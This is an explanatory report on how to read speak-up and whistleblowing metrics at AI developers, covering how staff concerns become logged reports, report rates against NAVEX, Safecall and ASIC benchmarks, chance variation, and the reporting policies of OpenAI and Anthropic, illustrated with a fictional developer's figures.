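# Interpreting speak-up metrics at AI developers: report volumes, substantiation rates and retaliation claims

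## How a staff concern at an AI developer becomes a figure

A speak-up system is the set of channels, people and rules through which an organisation's staff raise concerns and the organisation handles them. In a large company, it usually consists of a telephone hotline and a web form, both of which can be used anonymously, and a compliance or human resources team that handles the reports. Staff at companies that develop advanced AI use these systems to report ordinary matters such as fraud or harassment, and also AI safety concerns, which are concerns that a model, product or decision could cause harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

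The records of these systems provide speak-up metrics: how many reports the company received, how quickly it closed them, how many it upheld, and how many of the people who reported say the company punished them for it. Auditors, board members and regulators rely on these figures because they cannot read every case file. *AI Companies*, an open call by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, gives a longer list of possible metrics. It includes the share of anonymous reports over time, the percentage of people who left the company after reporting, and survey results on whether staff know and trust the system. According to AIWI, no major AI company publishes such figures.

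Anyone who obtains an AI developer's speak-up metrics has to know how an employee's concern comes to be counted, because most concerns are never counted.

### The path of a concern

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer believes that the safety tests before a launch were too limited to catch a dangerous ability in the model. She mentions it to a colleague, and nothing changes. The developer can learn what share of its staff see an unresolved problem, as she does, only by asking them, for instance in an anonymous survey, because hotline records cover only the people who contacted the hotline.

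She then decides whether to raise it. Again, only a survey can measure what share of those who saw a problem spoke up about it. In interviews with current and former insiders at frontier AI companies, AIWI found that many did not know or understand their company's internal reporting system, and some suspected that a report would be useless or even a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on reporting. AIWI campaigns on this issue and gives no counts, so the interviews are better evidence that these fears exist than of how common they are.

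Company guidance also filters concerns before anyone counts them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is sensible advice in a research company, where people often disagree.

If the engineer speaks up, she could tell her manager, object in the launch review, post in a relevant chat channel, call the hotline, or go to a regulator or a journalist. These choices determine the channel mix and the split between named reports, whose author the case handler knows, and anonymous ones. Much of the most serious discussion may bypass the formal channels. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen people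 familiar with internal debates at the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones. Staff were clearly voicing AI safety concerns, but these could all be missing from both companies' counts of reports.

A concern becomes a report only when the organisation logs it as a case. The logged cases are counted to give the number of reports, which is divided by headcount to give the number per 100 employees. Whether a concern is logged depends largely on who hears it first. A manager may pass it to compliance, fix the problem quietly, or forget about it. OpenAI expects its managers to escalate concerns promptly through the reporting pathways, but a case log at any company cannot show how often managers fail to do so, because it contains only the concerns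 that were logged.

Next, the handler triages the report. They sort it into a category, check for conflicts of interest, and either send it to a team or take it no further. OpenAI, for example, warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. These decisions determine the mix of categories and the share of reports that are investigated.

The investigation and the answer produce the two figures that boards see most often. Time to closure is the number of days from receipt of a report to the decision that ends the case. Among closed reports with a determination, the substantiation rate is the share in which the investigator found the allegation wholly or partly true. When someone reports misconduct at OpenAI, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved, tries to determine whether someone broke a law or policy, then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate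 manager. AI safety concerns instead go through a review with subject-matter experts that the company says is "not considered a formal investigation", so a word like "substantiated" fits them less well.

The last stage covers what happens to reporters after they raise a concern. Its figures are retaliation claims, meaning reporters' allegations that the company treated them worse for speaking up, and reporters' later performance ratings, pay and departures. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a recent dispute in which three former employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, allege that OpenAI used pretexts to dismiss them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says that they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, an allegation made to a broadcaster enters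 a company's retaliation figures only if someone at the company logs it. A dismissed employee counts among "reporters who left" only if that person had earlier made a report that the company could link to them by name.

### A fictional developer and its figures

No real data from an AI developer are available for the arithmetic, so the numbers below are for a fictional, mid-sized developer.

| Item | Value |
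|---|---|
| Average headcount over the year | 4,000 |
| Channels that feed the log | Hotline and web form only |
| Reports in the year | 36 |
| Named reports | 20, from 20 people |
| Anonymous reports | 16 |
| AI safety concerns among the 36 | 8 |
| Closed reports | 30, with a median of 24 days |
| Substantiated reports among the 30 | 12 |
| Open reports | 6, after 60 to 200 days; 4 are AI safety concerns |
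| Closed AI safety concerns | 4, of which 1 substantiated |
| Retaliation claims | 1, from a named reporter to HR, logged outside the 36 |
| Named reporters over three years | 40, of whom 10 left within 12 months |

The basic figures come from division, but the denominator changes from line to line. The substantiation rate here is based on the assumption that all 30 closed reports ended in a determination.

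| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 36 ÷ 4,000 × 100 | 0.9 |
| Anonymous share | 16 ÷ 36 | 44% |
| AI safety share | 8 ÷ 36 | 22% |
| Median time to closure | Middle value of the 30 closed reports | 24 days |
| Substantiation rate | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |
| Retaliation claims per named reporter | 1 ÷ 20 | 5% |
| Departures within 12 months | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |

Half of the 8 AI safety concerns are still open, compared with 2 of the 28 other reports. A dashboard with only the right-hand column would not show this difference. The median of 24 days also excludes the six oldest unanswered cases, because it is calculated only from closed reports.

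### What goes into a count

The path up to the log can be written as one multiplication:

**reports = staff × share who see an unresolved problem × share of those who speak × share of those concerns that the developer logs**

This is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, so there is nothing to test. It is useful for showing how many different workplaces fit the same count. The three below would each produce the fictional developer's 36 reports.

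| Situation | See a problem | Speak | Logged | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few problems, open staff, full log | 1% (40 people) | 90% (36) | 100% | 36 |
| Many problems, silent staff | 10% (400 people) | 10% (40) | 90% | 36 |
| Willing staff, narrow log | 5% (200 people) | 60% (120) | 30% | 36 |

In the first workplace, four people kept a problem to themselves. In the second, 360 did. In the third, 80 people stayed silent and another 84 spoke up but their concerns were never logged, perhaps because they told a manager or wrote in a chat thread. A board would want to leave things alone in the first case, find out what people are afraid of in the second, and fix the record-keeping in the third, but it can't tell from the number 36 which case it is facing.

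To separate the three shares, an auditor needs outside information on at least two of them. A staff survey could supply the first two. If its answers implied that about 200 people saw an unresolved problem and about 120 spoke up, the logging share would be 36 ÷ 120, or 30%. Rough estimates of each share are more useful than a precise figure for their product, even though survey answers contain errors and people differ over what counts as a problem. Such differences are particularly likely in AI safety, where two competent researchers can disagree about the danger shown by the same test results.

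Changes over time raise the same difficulty. Suppose the developer in the third row starts to log concerns that staff bring to their managers, and the logging share doubles to 60%. The count rises from 36 to 72 that year, even though staff noticed no more problems and were no more willing to mention them. Someone who had only the two totals might wrongly conclude that conduct had become much worse or that the speak-up culture had greatly improved.

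The simple form of the identity assumes one concern per person and one report per concern, but real logs don't always fit that pattern. The fictional developer's 20 named reports came from 20 people, while its 16 anonymous reports could have come from 16 people or from five. The simple form also assumes that the headcount includes everyone who can report, though headcounts often exclude contractors.

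### Counting rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

The logging share depends largely on definitions, not just on diligence, and the two developers with the most public detail use different ones.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Staff may take a misconduct concern straight to their manager, compliance, HR, the legal department, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, the company's anonymous channel. OpenAI prefers that staff discuss AI safety concerns in the ordinary course of research, product development and launches because, it says, these concerns take a lot of context to evaluate. It asks staff to raise them under the policy when discussion is not addressing them, although anyone may go to compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats the separate category as a clear improvement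 on the 2024 version, whose scope AIWI had found confusing. AIWI also found nothing in the new policy about performance indicators for the system.

The preference for discussion is defensible, because an engineer who doubts a test should talk to the people who ran it before she opens a case. But it means that a count of AI safety reports at OpenAI would mostly include concerns that discussion had failed to settle or that people were unwilling to discuss openly. Misconduct reports are not filtered in this way. If OpenAI had ten misconduct reports for every AI safety report, that would not show that its staff worried ten times as much about misconduct.

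The two categories can also be hard to tell apart. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks from its models, as an example of an AI safety concern, but it counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A skipped test could therefore fit either category, depending on whether someone skipped it on purpose. The person at intake has to guess whether it was intentional before anyone has looked into the facts, and only one of the two categories leads to a formal investigation.

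Under Anthropic's reporting policy of February 2026, an informal conversation is not a "report" until someone formally submits it, so a researcher could tell a responsible executive about a suspected breach without adding to the count. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the version published in December 2025 covers only suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, and leaves other misconduct and breaches of law to policies that Anthropic had not made public. The December version also commits Anthropic to monitoring and reviewing how the policy works, which AIWI calls a first among frontier developers.

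Staff can also raise concerns outside the formal reporting line. On its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists three main channels for AI safety concerns: an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum where staff share concerns and suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for potential violations of its RSP commitments. If the anonymous channel received fewer than ten reports in a year while the forum held hundreds of posts, as might happen, either figure would be an honest answer to how many safety concerns staff had raised.

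METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was checking Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. It asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the risk report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

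This zero is a rare public figure from a frontier developer's speak-up system, and it is good news as far as it goes. But METR had asked about whistleblowing in general, and the answer, as METR relays it, covered only reports of RSP noncompliance on one subject. An employee's concern that the risk report was overconfident would not be counted unless the employee also thought the report broke the RSP. A concern raised in chat might not be counted either, if Anthropic was already applying the rule about informal conversations that it set down in 2026. In the same review, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that finding none would be more convincing evidence. That advice was about incidents of all sorts, and it applies equally to reports.

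Differences in report counts between AI developers would partly reflect which concerns each company's policy covers. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released companies' own answers to a survey on their whistleblowing policies. From five types of concern that a policy might explicitly cover, xAI selected only violations of law. Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected all five, including credible safety concerns that break no specific policy. OpenAI selected all except misleading communications about AI capabilities. Based on these answers, a concern about a lawful but reckless launch would be in scope at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but might fall outside xAI's system.

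### What to settle before reading any number

An auditor should therefore get the counting rules in writing before looking at the counts, and should ask whether they changed during the period.

The figure depends first on which channels the developer counts. The fictional developer logs only concerns that arrive by hotline or web form, so a concern taken to a manager, HR or the legal department is missing from the 36. The retaliation claim, for example, went to HR, so a board member who read only the speak-up log would conclude that nobody had made one. The remedy is to list every place where staff can take a concern and ask who keeps a record there. Adding the whole HR log would be a mistake because it would bring in pay disputes and quarrels between colleagues, but someone should search it for matters that belong with the reports.

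A developer also needs a rule for duplicates, because it could log three engineers' reports about the same launch as three reports or one. If three of the fictional developer's 12 substantiated reports concerned a single event, merging them would leave 34 reports instead of 36 and lower the substantiation rate from 12 out of 30 (40%) to 10 out of 28 (36%). Counting events gives a better idea of how much went wrong, while counting reports shows how many people were worried enough to write in. It is best to keep both counts and calculate the rate from the same one every year.

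Some entries in a log are inquiries, in which a person asks what the rules are without accusing anyone. For example, an employee might ask whether she may discuss test results with an outside researcher. OpenAI tells staff who are unsure whether something amounts to misconduct to report it anyway, which helps catch problems early but is bound to bring in borderline entries. Inquiries add to the volume of reports but contain no allegation to substantiate. If handlers close them as "unsubstantiated", the substantiation rate becomes misleadingly low. The auditor can check how handlers coded inquiries by reading a sample of closed cases.

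Contractors can distort both the report count and the headcount used to calculate a reporting rate. OpenAI's policy covers its extended workforce but asks these workers to go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency, so some of their concerns will be in another company's files. In the Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind answered that contractors and former employees have a more limited set of reporting channels than current staff. Conversely, the rate is too high when contractors can use the hotline but the headcount omits them. If 1,000 contractors had access to the fictional developer's hotline, the rate would be 36 ÷ 5,000 × 100, or 0.72 per 100 people, a fifth lower than the 0.9 on the dashboard.

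The hardest question for an AI developer is how to treat concerns raised in chat threads and launch reviews, where most AI safety disagreements probably take place. If it logged every objection as a case, researchers would become guarded, and the developer would lose the open argument that catches most problems early. But if it logged none, it would have no record of the objections it overrode. A workable compromise is a written rule for when an objection becomes a report, for example when the person who raised it asks, or when a launch goes ahead with the objection unanswered. The auditor can then sample the year's launch reviews, count the objections that met the rule, and check how many were logged. If the fictional developer had gone ahead with launches despite a dozen unanswered objections and logged none of them, its 8 AI safety reports would be 40% of the true number.

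## Measuring report volume and comparing it with benchmarks

Once an auditor knows what a developer counts as a report, the next step is to adjust the count for the size of the company:

**reports per 100 employees = reports in the year ÷ average headcount × 100**

Most mistakes come from the headcount, because an AI developer can grow a lot within a year. Suppose the fictional developer received 36 reports in a year when it grew steadily from 3,000 staff to 5,000. Its average headcount is 4,000, so its rate is 0.9 reports per 100 staff. Dividing by the year-end headcount would give 0.72, and dividing by the January headcount would give 1.2.

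The midpoint between the year's first and last headcounts is an accurate average only when growth is steady. If a company had 3,000 staff for nine months and then 5,000 for three months after buying a rival, the midpoint would be 4,000 but the true average 3,500. Averaging the twelve month-end headcounts is safer. The headcount should also cover the same people as the report log. A developer that belongs to a larger group, as Google DeepMind does, needs its own headcount and report count, because readers could learn little about the AI unit from a rate for the whole group.

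### How far a count can move by chance

The fictional developer could have received 30 reports, or 42, by chance, even with the same problems and the same willingness among staff to report. A 95% interval is the range of underlying rates that are consistent with the observed count, given this chance variation.

If reports arrive independently and at a steady pace, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. For 36 reports, the standard deviation is about 6, so an approximate 95% interval is 36 plus or minus 12, or 24 to 48 reports. The exact interval is 25.2 to 49.8 reports, or **0.63 to 1.25 per 100 employees**. The lower end is the long-run average at which a year with 36 or more reports would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper end is the average at which a year with 36 or fewer would have the same chance.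 In a spreadsheet, the two ends for a count of n are CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2n)/2 and CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2n+2)/2.

Smaller counts give much wider intervals relative to the rate. The 8 AI safety concerns amount to 0.2 per 100 employees, with an interval of about 0.09 to 0.39, so the upper bound is more than four times the lower.

The assumption that reports are independent often fails. Several people may report the same launch, or a news story may prompt many reports at once. If the 36 reports came from only 18 events, each reported by two people, the interval should be calculated from the 18 events and would widen to about 0.53 to 1.42. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for changes in what the developer logs.

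The same reasoning helps with comparisons over time. For two years with equal headcount, an analyst can divide the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum. Chance often produces results below about 2. A rise from 36 reports to 48 gives 12 ÷ √84, or 1.3, which is weak evidence that anything changed. The total would have to reach about 56 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the AI safety concerns would have to rise from 8 to about 19. If a board asks for an explanation of every quarterly change, most of the explanations it gets will be for changes due to chance.

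### How NAVEX builds its benchmark

NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case-management software, publishes what it calls the largest dataset of its kind. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 customer organisations with about 77 million employees in total. NAVEX calculates each organisation's reporting rate and then takes the median.

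Using the median makes a large difference. Dividing all the reports by all the employees would give about 3.1 per 100 employees, nearly twice the median of 1.65, because some organisations have extremely high rates. A tenth of them are above 13.6. High rates also raise the mean, which is 3.52 even after NAVEX removes the top and bottom 5% of organisations.

| NAVEX organisations, 2025 | Median reports per 100 employees | Middle half |
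|---|---|---|
| All | 1.65 | 0.71 to 4.36 |
| Log hotline and web reports only | 1.06 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Log reports from all sources | 2.36 | 1.0 to 6.5 |
| Public companies | 1.19 | 0.57 to 2.70 |
| Private companies | 1.94 | 0.77 to 5.31 |

The largest practical difference is between organisations that log only hotline and web reports and those that also log conversations with managers, emails and letters. NAVEX concludes that wider tracking gives a fuller picture. This is surely true, but NAVEX compares different organisations rather than following the same ones before and after a change, and those that log everything may also differ in other ways. A developer that starts to log every source should expect its rate to rise, though not necessarily to 2.36.

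Median report volume varies almost as much with the location of an organisation's headquarters. NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) gives medians of 1.86 for North America, 0.83 for Asia Pacific and 0.77 for Europe. Medians also differ by logging practice within regions. In Europe, the median was 0.50 for organisations that logged only hotline and web reports and 0.95 for those that logged all sources. In North America, the medians were about 1.1 and 2.65 respectively.

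The volume chapter of NAVEX's public report gives no separate rate for "Information", the industry category an AI developer would look for, although NAVEX lists it among its top industries. NAVEX sells custom benchmarks by industry, and an auditor with a budget could ask for one and how many organisations it covers.

Three details of the method affect any comparison:

- NAVEX tells organisations to include every report, and 8% of the reports in its data are inquiries. A developer that removes inquiries from its own count has to put them back before comparing.
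- Roughly a tenth of reports come from customers, suppliers and other outsiders, who are not part of the headcount. A developer whose log takes reports only from staff will have a somewhat lower rate for that reason alone.
- NAVEX's instructions say to divide by the number of employees and to consider large changes in staffing. They do not specify an average, so its customers may not all do what the formula above requires.

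NAVEX has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. It advises organisations to bring all their channels into one case-management system, a product it sells, and two of the report's five named authors work in content marketing. This is little reason to distrust the counts, which come from case records, but more reason to be cautious when NAVEX treats rising volume as good news.

The overall median report volume rose from 1.47 in 2022 to a record 1.65 in 2025, but among organisations that log only hotline and web reports it was 1.08 in 2022 and 1.06 in 2025. The growth came from organisations that log all sources, where the median rose from 2.08 to 2.36. A developer with a hotline-only log and a flat rate has therefore kept pace with similar organisations, even if it has fallen behind the overall median.

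### The silent companies are missing

NAVEX includes an organisation only if it received at least 10 reports in the year. This keeps out rates that rest on two or three reports, but it also sets a floor on the rates that can appear:

**lowest possible rate in the data = 10 ÷ headcount × 100**

Because the benchmark includes only companies with 10 or more reports a year, a company with 300 staff can appear only if it receives at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees. The minimum is 1.0 for a company with 1,000 staff and 0.25 for one with 4,000. If a thousand companies of 300 people each had an underlying rate of 1 per 100, they would average three reports a year each, but about one of them would receive 10 or more by chance. Only that company would enter the benchmark, at more than three times its underlying rate.

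The exclusion of small companies with few reports probably explains much of an odd pattern in NAVEX's size bands. In 2025 the median report volume was 3.27 for organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, 1.01 for those with 2,500 to 5,999, and between 1.1 and 1.25 for all larger bands. Small companies may really generate more reports per head, but nobody can measure that tendency from data that exclude those with few reports.

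Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), included companies with few or no reports in its survey and found the opposite pattern. It asked 134 companies how many whistleblower disclosures they had received between July 2024 and June 2025, and 22% said none. Among companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, 57% had none, compared with 4% of those with 5,000 or more. Even among companies with a dedicated web page for reports, the median was 0.15 disclosures per 100 employees for the smallest group and 0.45 for the largest. Australian law and counting rules differ from those of NAVEX's customers, so NAVEX's entry rule may not explain the whole reversal.

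ASIC's figures also allow a rough estimate of how excluding companies with no disclosures affects the benchmark. The median across all its companies was 0.22. Based on ASIC's published distribution, dropping the 22% with no disclosures raises the median to somewhere between 0.26 and 0.50, even though no company's reporting has changed. NAVEX shows the same effect in its appendix with invented numbers, where several values fall to zero and the median rises once a rule removes the zeros.

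The benchmark excludes companies with fewer than 10 reports. This is a modest problem for a developer with 4,000 staff, because at that size only companies with rates below 0.25 per 100 employees are missing. For an AI start-up of 300 people, however, the small-company median of 3.27 is close to useless. A start-up with four reports in a year would have a rate of 1.3 and would appear to have serious under-reporting, although the benchmark excludes every company with so few reports.

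### Choosing what to compare with

Other datasets give much lower rates than NAVEX's. Safecall's *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers about 1,200 organisations that use the British vendor's external phone line and web portal. It found an average of one report per 365 employees, or 0.27 per 100. Technology and pharmaceuticals tied for the lowest rate among its 28 sectors, at about one report per 1,000 employees. Safecall's figures are lowered by the exclusion of concerns that staff raise through internal channels, and the company has a commercial interest in promoting its services.

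ASIC does not sell hotlines, and it chose its companies mostly at random within quotas for industry, size and stock-market listing. But the companies supplied their own numbers, some of them approximate, and ASIC did not verify them. Medians varied widely by industry, with 1.41 in mining and 0.12 in health care. Three information media and telecommunications companies averaged 9,100 staff and about 75 disclosures each, or roughly 0.8 disclosures per 100 staff. That is eight times Safecall's technology rate, but it is hard to interpret with only three companies.

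The fictional developer's rate of 0.9 can therefore look poor, normal or excellent:

| Comparator | Typical rate | How 0.9 looks |
|---|---|---|
| NAVEX, all sources | 2.36 | Below the middle half |
| NAVEX, all organisations | 1.65 | In the lower part of the middle half |
| NAVEX, hotline and web only | 1.06 | Slightly below the median |
| NAVEX, 2,500 to 5,999 staff | 1.01 | Slightly below the median |
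| NAVEX, Europe, hotline and web only | 0.50 | Almost double |
| Safecall, all clients | 0.27 | More than triple |
| ASIC, all companies | 0.22 | About four times as high |
| Safecall, technology | 0.10 | Nine times as high |

A compliance team that wanted praise could quote real figures from the bottom of this table, and a critic could do the same from the top.

The best way to avoid picking a benchmark to suit the result is to choose it before calculating the rate, record the reason, and use the same one each year. The first criterion should be which channels the log covers, because that alone more than doubles NAVEX's median. Region should come second and size third. Industry would be a good criterion if the data were better, but a close industry match is of little use if the vendor counts different channels.

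On this basis, the fictional developer belongs with the organisations that log only hotline and web reports. Its rate of 0.9 is ordinary for that group. The group's median of 1.06 is within the developer's interval of 0.63 to 1.25, so the small shortfall could easily be due to chance. The rate would be below the middle half of organisations that log all sources, which starts at 1.0, but that comparison would be unfair because the developer did not try to count concerns from every source. To compare itself with those organisations, it should find out how many concerns reached managers and HR, and then calculate a second rate that includes them.

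Even careful readers can choose the wrong benchmark figure. ASIC compared its median of 0.22 with a NAVEX median of 2.21 for 2024, which it described as the figure for NAVEX's global client base. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) gives 2.21 as the median for organisations that log reports from all sources. The median was 1.57 for all organisations and 1.04 for those that log only hotline and web reports. ASIC had asked about designated whistleblower channels, so a figure nearer 1.04 would have been a fairer match, and would have reduced the apparent gap from ten times to about five. ASIC's conclusion still holds, since 0.22 is low against all three medians, and it warned that the datasets were not directly comparable.

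Even a well-matched benchmark can only justify looking more closely. It describes how many reports other organisations receive, and nobody has shown that they receive enough. If staff at half of NAVEX's customers were afraid to report, the median would be lower and a company with the same problem would look normal. NAVEX writes that there are no "right" outcomes and that a result outside the range is "a good prompt to take a closer look". But it also describes some of its ranges as "acceptable", which a board could easily mistake for a pass mark.

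An auditor who finds a rate outside the range should first check the headcount and the counting rules, since these are the easiest explanations to test. ASIC suggests that companies with few disclosures ask whether staff know about and trust the programme, whether reporting is easy and safe, and whether the company records disclosures correctly. Volume data cannot show whether a low rate reflects fear or a healthy workplace. An auditor should also run some of these checks when the rate is inside the range, particularly at an AI developer, where the total may include very few of the concerns that matter most to outsiders.

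### AI safety concerns have no benchmark

Workplace complaints are the most common kind of report in these datasets. In NAVEX's data for 2025, the category that covers harassment, discrimination, incivility, pay and similar matters made up 48% of all reports. HR matters made up 54% of Safecall's reports. In ASIC's survey, 68% of companies said workplace mistreatment, disputes or grievances were the wrongdoing reported most often.

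Every employee has colleagues, a manager and a salary, so anyone can have a complaint about them, and the person affected usually knows what happened. Far fewer people are in a position to notice false accounts or a badly designed safety test. Many organisations also present the hotline as a place to bring personal problems.

As a result, the headline rate depends heavily on workplace complaints. The fictional developer received 8 AI safety concerns and 28 other reports. If it received 36 workplace complaints and no AI safety concerns next year, its rate would still be 0.9 and its position against every benchmark would be unchanged. A developer could also have a low rate because it sends workplace complaints to a separate HR system, even if its safety channel works well. Any report to a board should therefore list the number of AI safety concerns separately.

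The same problem arises with a channel that takes only certain subjects, such as Anthropic's anonymous channel for potential violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Comparing its volume with NAVEX's 1.06 would be unfair, because about half of a typical organisation's reports concern workplace conduct and would not be eligible. Without them, the typical rate would be very roughly 0.5 per 100. About half of the remaining reports in NAVEX's data are in two catch-all categories, and the largest named subjects among the rest are physical safety at work, data privacy and conflicts of interest.

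None of NAVEX's 24 report types fits AI safety concerns. The closest is "Product Quality and Safety", which includes allegations that a product is unsafe for its intended use or puts others at risk. It accounted for 0.69% of reports in 2025, or about 0.02 per 100 employees across the dataset. The fictional developer receives ten times as many AI safety concerns, 0.2 per 100 employees, but this is not evidence of an unusually open culture or an unusually dangerous product. A large share of an AI developer's staff design products, unlike most of the 77 million employees in NAVEX's dataset. An AI safety concern also need not involve a defect or a broken rule.

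Different developers could also put the same concern in different categories. One might file it under "Product Quality and Safety" and another under "Other Business Integrity", a catch-all category that includes matters such as industry-specific policies and accounted for 23% of NAVEX's reports. An outsider who compared the two developers by category would find a large difference caused entirely by how they classified reports.

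Until several AI developers publish counts under a shared definition, the most useful comparison is with the same developer's earlier years. A separate rate for staff in a position to notice safety problems also helps. If 1,500 of the fictional developer's 4,000 staff worked on models or products, and all 8 concerns came from them, the rate in that group would be 0.53 per 100. Neither figure shows how many concerns staff should have raised, but a fall in the rate for technical staff would at least show that people in a position to notice safety problems were raising fewer concerns per person.

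### How many reports to expect

Board members often find numbers of reports easier to think about than rates, so the table below converts three sets of benchmark rates into yearly totals for developers of different sizes. For a real developer, the auditor should use that developer's average headcount for the year.

| Average headcount | Safecall technology rate (0.10) | NAVEX hotline and web only, middle half (0.5 to 2.5) | NAVEX all sources, middle half (1.0 to 6.5) |
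|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 or 1 | 3 to 13 | 5 to 33 |
| 1,500 | 1 or 2 | 8 to 38 | 15 to 98 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 20 to 100 | 40 to 260 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 40 to 200 | 80 to 520 |

The ranges are so wide that only extreme totals stand out, and a count of zero can mean little at a small company. A developer with 500 staff and an underlying rate of 1.06 reports per 100 employees would expect about five reports a year and would receive none in only one year out of 200. At Safecall's technology rate, it would expect one report every two years, and most years would have none. The 95% interval for zero reports at this size runs from 0 to 0.74 per 100 employees. That is compatible with a hotline that almost nobody uses, but also with a rate well inside the middle half for organisations that log only hotline and web reports.

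Chance is a poor explanation for a year without a single report at a company with 4,000 staff, because even at the technology rate this would happen only about 2% of the time. Yet 4 of the 27 companies with 2,500 to 4,999 employees in ASIC's survey said they had received no disclosures. An auditor who finds no reports at a company of that size should start by testing whether the hotline works.

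## Working out whether low volume means fear or health

The fictional developer's 8 AI safety concerns could be good news or bad. They could mean that 10 people saw a problem and 80% of them reported it, leaving two silent, or that 100 people saw one and 8% reported it, leaving 92 silent.

A fairly small survey could separate these two cases. If all the witnesses were among the 1,500 staff who work on models or products, an auditor could ask a random 300 of those staff whether they saw an unresolved safety problem that year. About 2 of the 300 would have seen one in the first case and about 20 in the second. Even if half of those 20 hid it from the survey too, the auditor would still hear from about 10 people, a result that would be hard to confuse with the 2 expected in the first case.

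The auditor would still not know why people kept quiet, and the remedy depends on the reason. Posters about the hotline, for example, won't help an engineer who already knows the number but is afraid to call it.

### Five explanations for few reports

The table lists the main explanations for low report volume and the other evidence an auditor should expect to find if each is true. It is meant for auditors who have already checked the counting rules, since a log that counts only some types of report can also produce a low number.

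| Explanation | What else the auditor should find |
|---|---|
| Few problems | Few incidents, few witnesses in a confidential survey, few outside complaints |
| Staff solve problems in ordinary discussion | Written objections in launch reviews, with answers and some changed plans |
| Staff do not know the channel | Few reports on any topic, and many staff who cannot say where they would report |
| Staff think reporting is useless | Good knowledge of the channel, and past reporters who never heard what happened |
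| Staff are afraid | Fewest reports about powerful people, complaints to outsiders, and survey answers that change when staff can deny them |

Several of these explanations can be true at once and reinforce each other. A little fear is enough to silence someone who expects a report to achieve nothing, and someone who is afraid may never ask how the channel works.

### Busy hotlines and lawsuits

Many boards assume that more reports mean more misconduct. Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University tested this on US public companies. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an early version of their study, with over 900 companies. Stubben and Welch measured how actively each company's staff used its internal reporting system, partly by the number of reports, and compared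 this with the lawsuits and settlements that followed.

In one study, companies with more active internal reporting systems had fewer legal problems. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending material lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements over the next year, and with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. The final version of the study, published in 2020, covers nearly two million reports at over 1,000 companies. According to AIWI's open call, the study also links higher report volume to fewer and smaller government fines.

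Companies with busier hotlines faced fewer lawsuits, which is good evidence against the boards' assumption as a general rule. If misconduct were the main reason some hotlines are busier than others, those companies should have faced more lawsuits.

The link between more reports and fewer lawsuits is only weak evidence that reports prevent lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with active systems were also older and more profitable, and that companies with weaker governance were less likely to use theirs actively. A competent management team might promote the hotline and also avoid lawsuits in other ways. Measuring reports first and lawsuits later does not remove this problem, because good management tends to last for years. Statistical controls account only for differences researchers can measure. A convincing test would be to promote the hotline at randomly chosen sites and compare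 later harm there with harm at the other sites.

The study's data came from NAVEX customers between 2004 and 2017, as Welch wrote in Security Magazine, so every company in it had already bought a hotline. Lawsuits are also an incomplete measure of harm, since an AI developer could release a dangerous model without being sued. The 6.9% difference in lawsuits is small for judging a single company, as it amounts to 9.3 lawsuits instead of 10. The finding is not enough for a board to treat a rise in its own reports as good news, but it gives even less reason to treat the rise as bad news.

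### Why threats make silence uninformative

When a manager frightens staff into not reporting, the fear is hard to detect from a report log. Chassang and Padró i Miquel, in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), model the problem as a game with three players. At a company, these could be a board that can intervene, a manager who may be misbehaving, and an employee who knows whether the manager is misbehaving. The board cannot verify what the employee reports, and the manager can threaten to punish the employee if the board intervenes.

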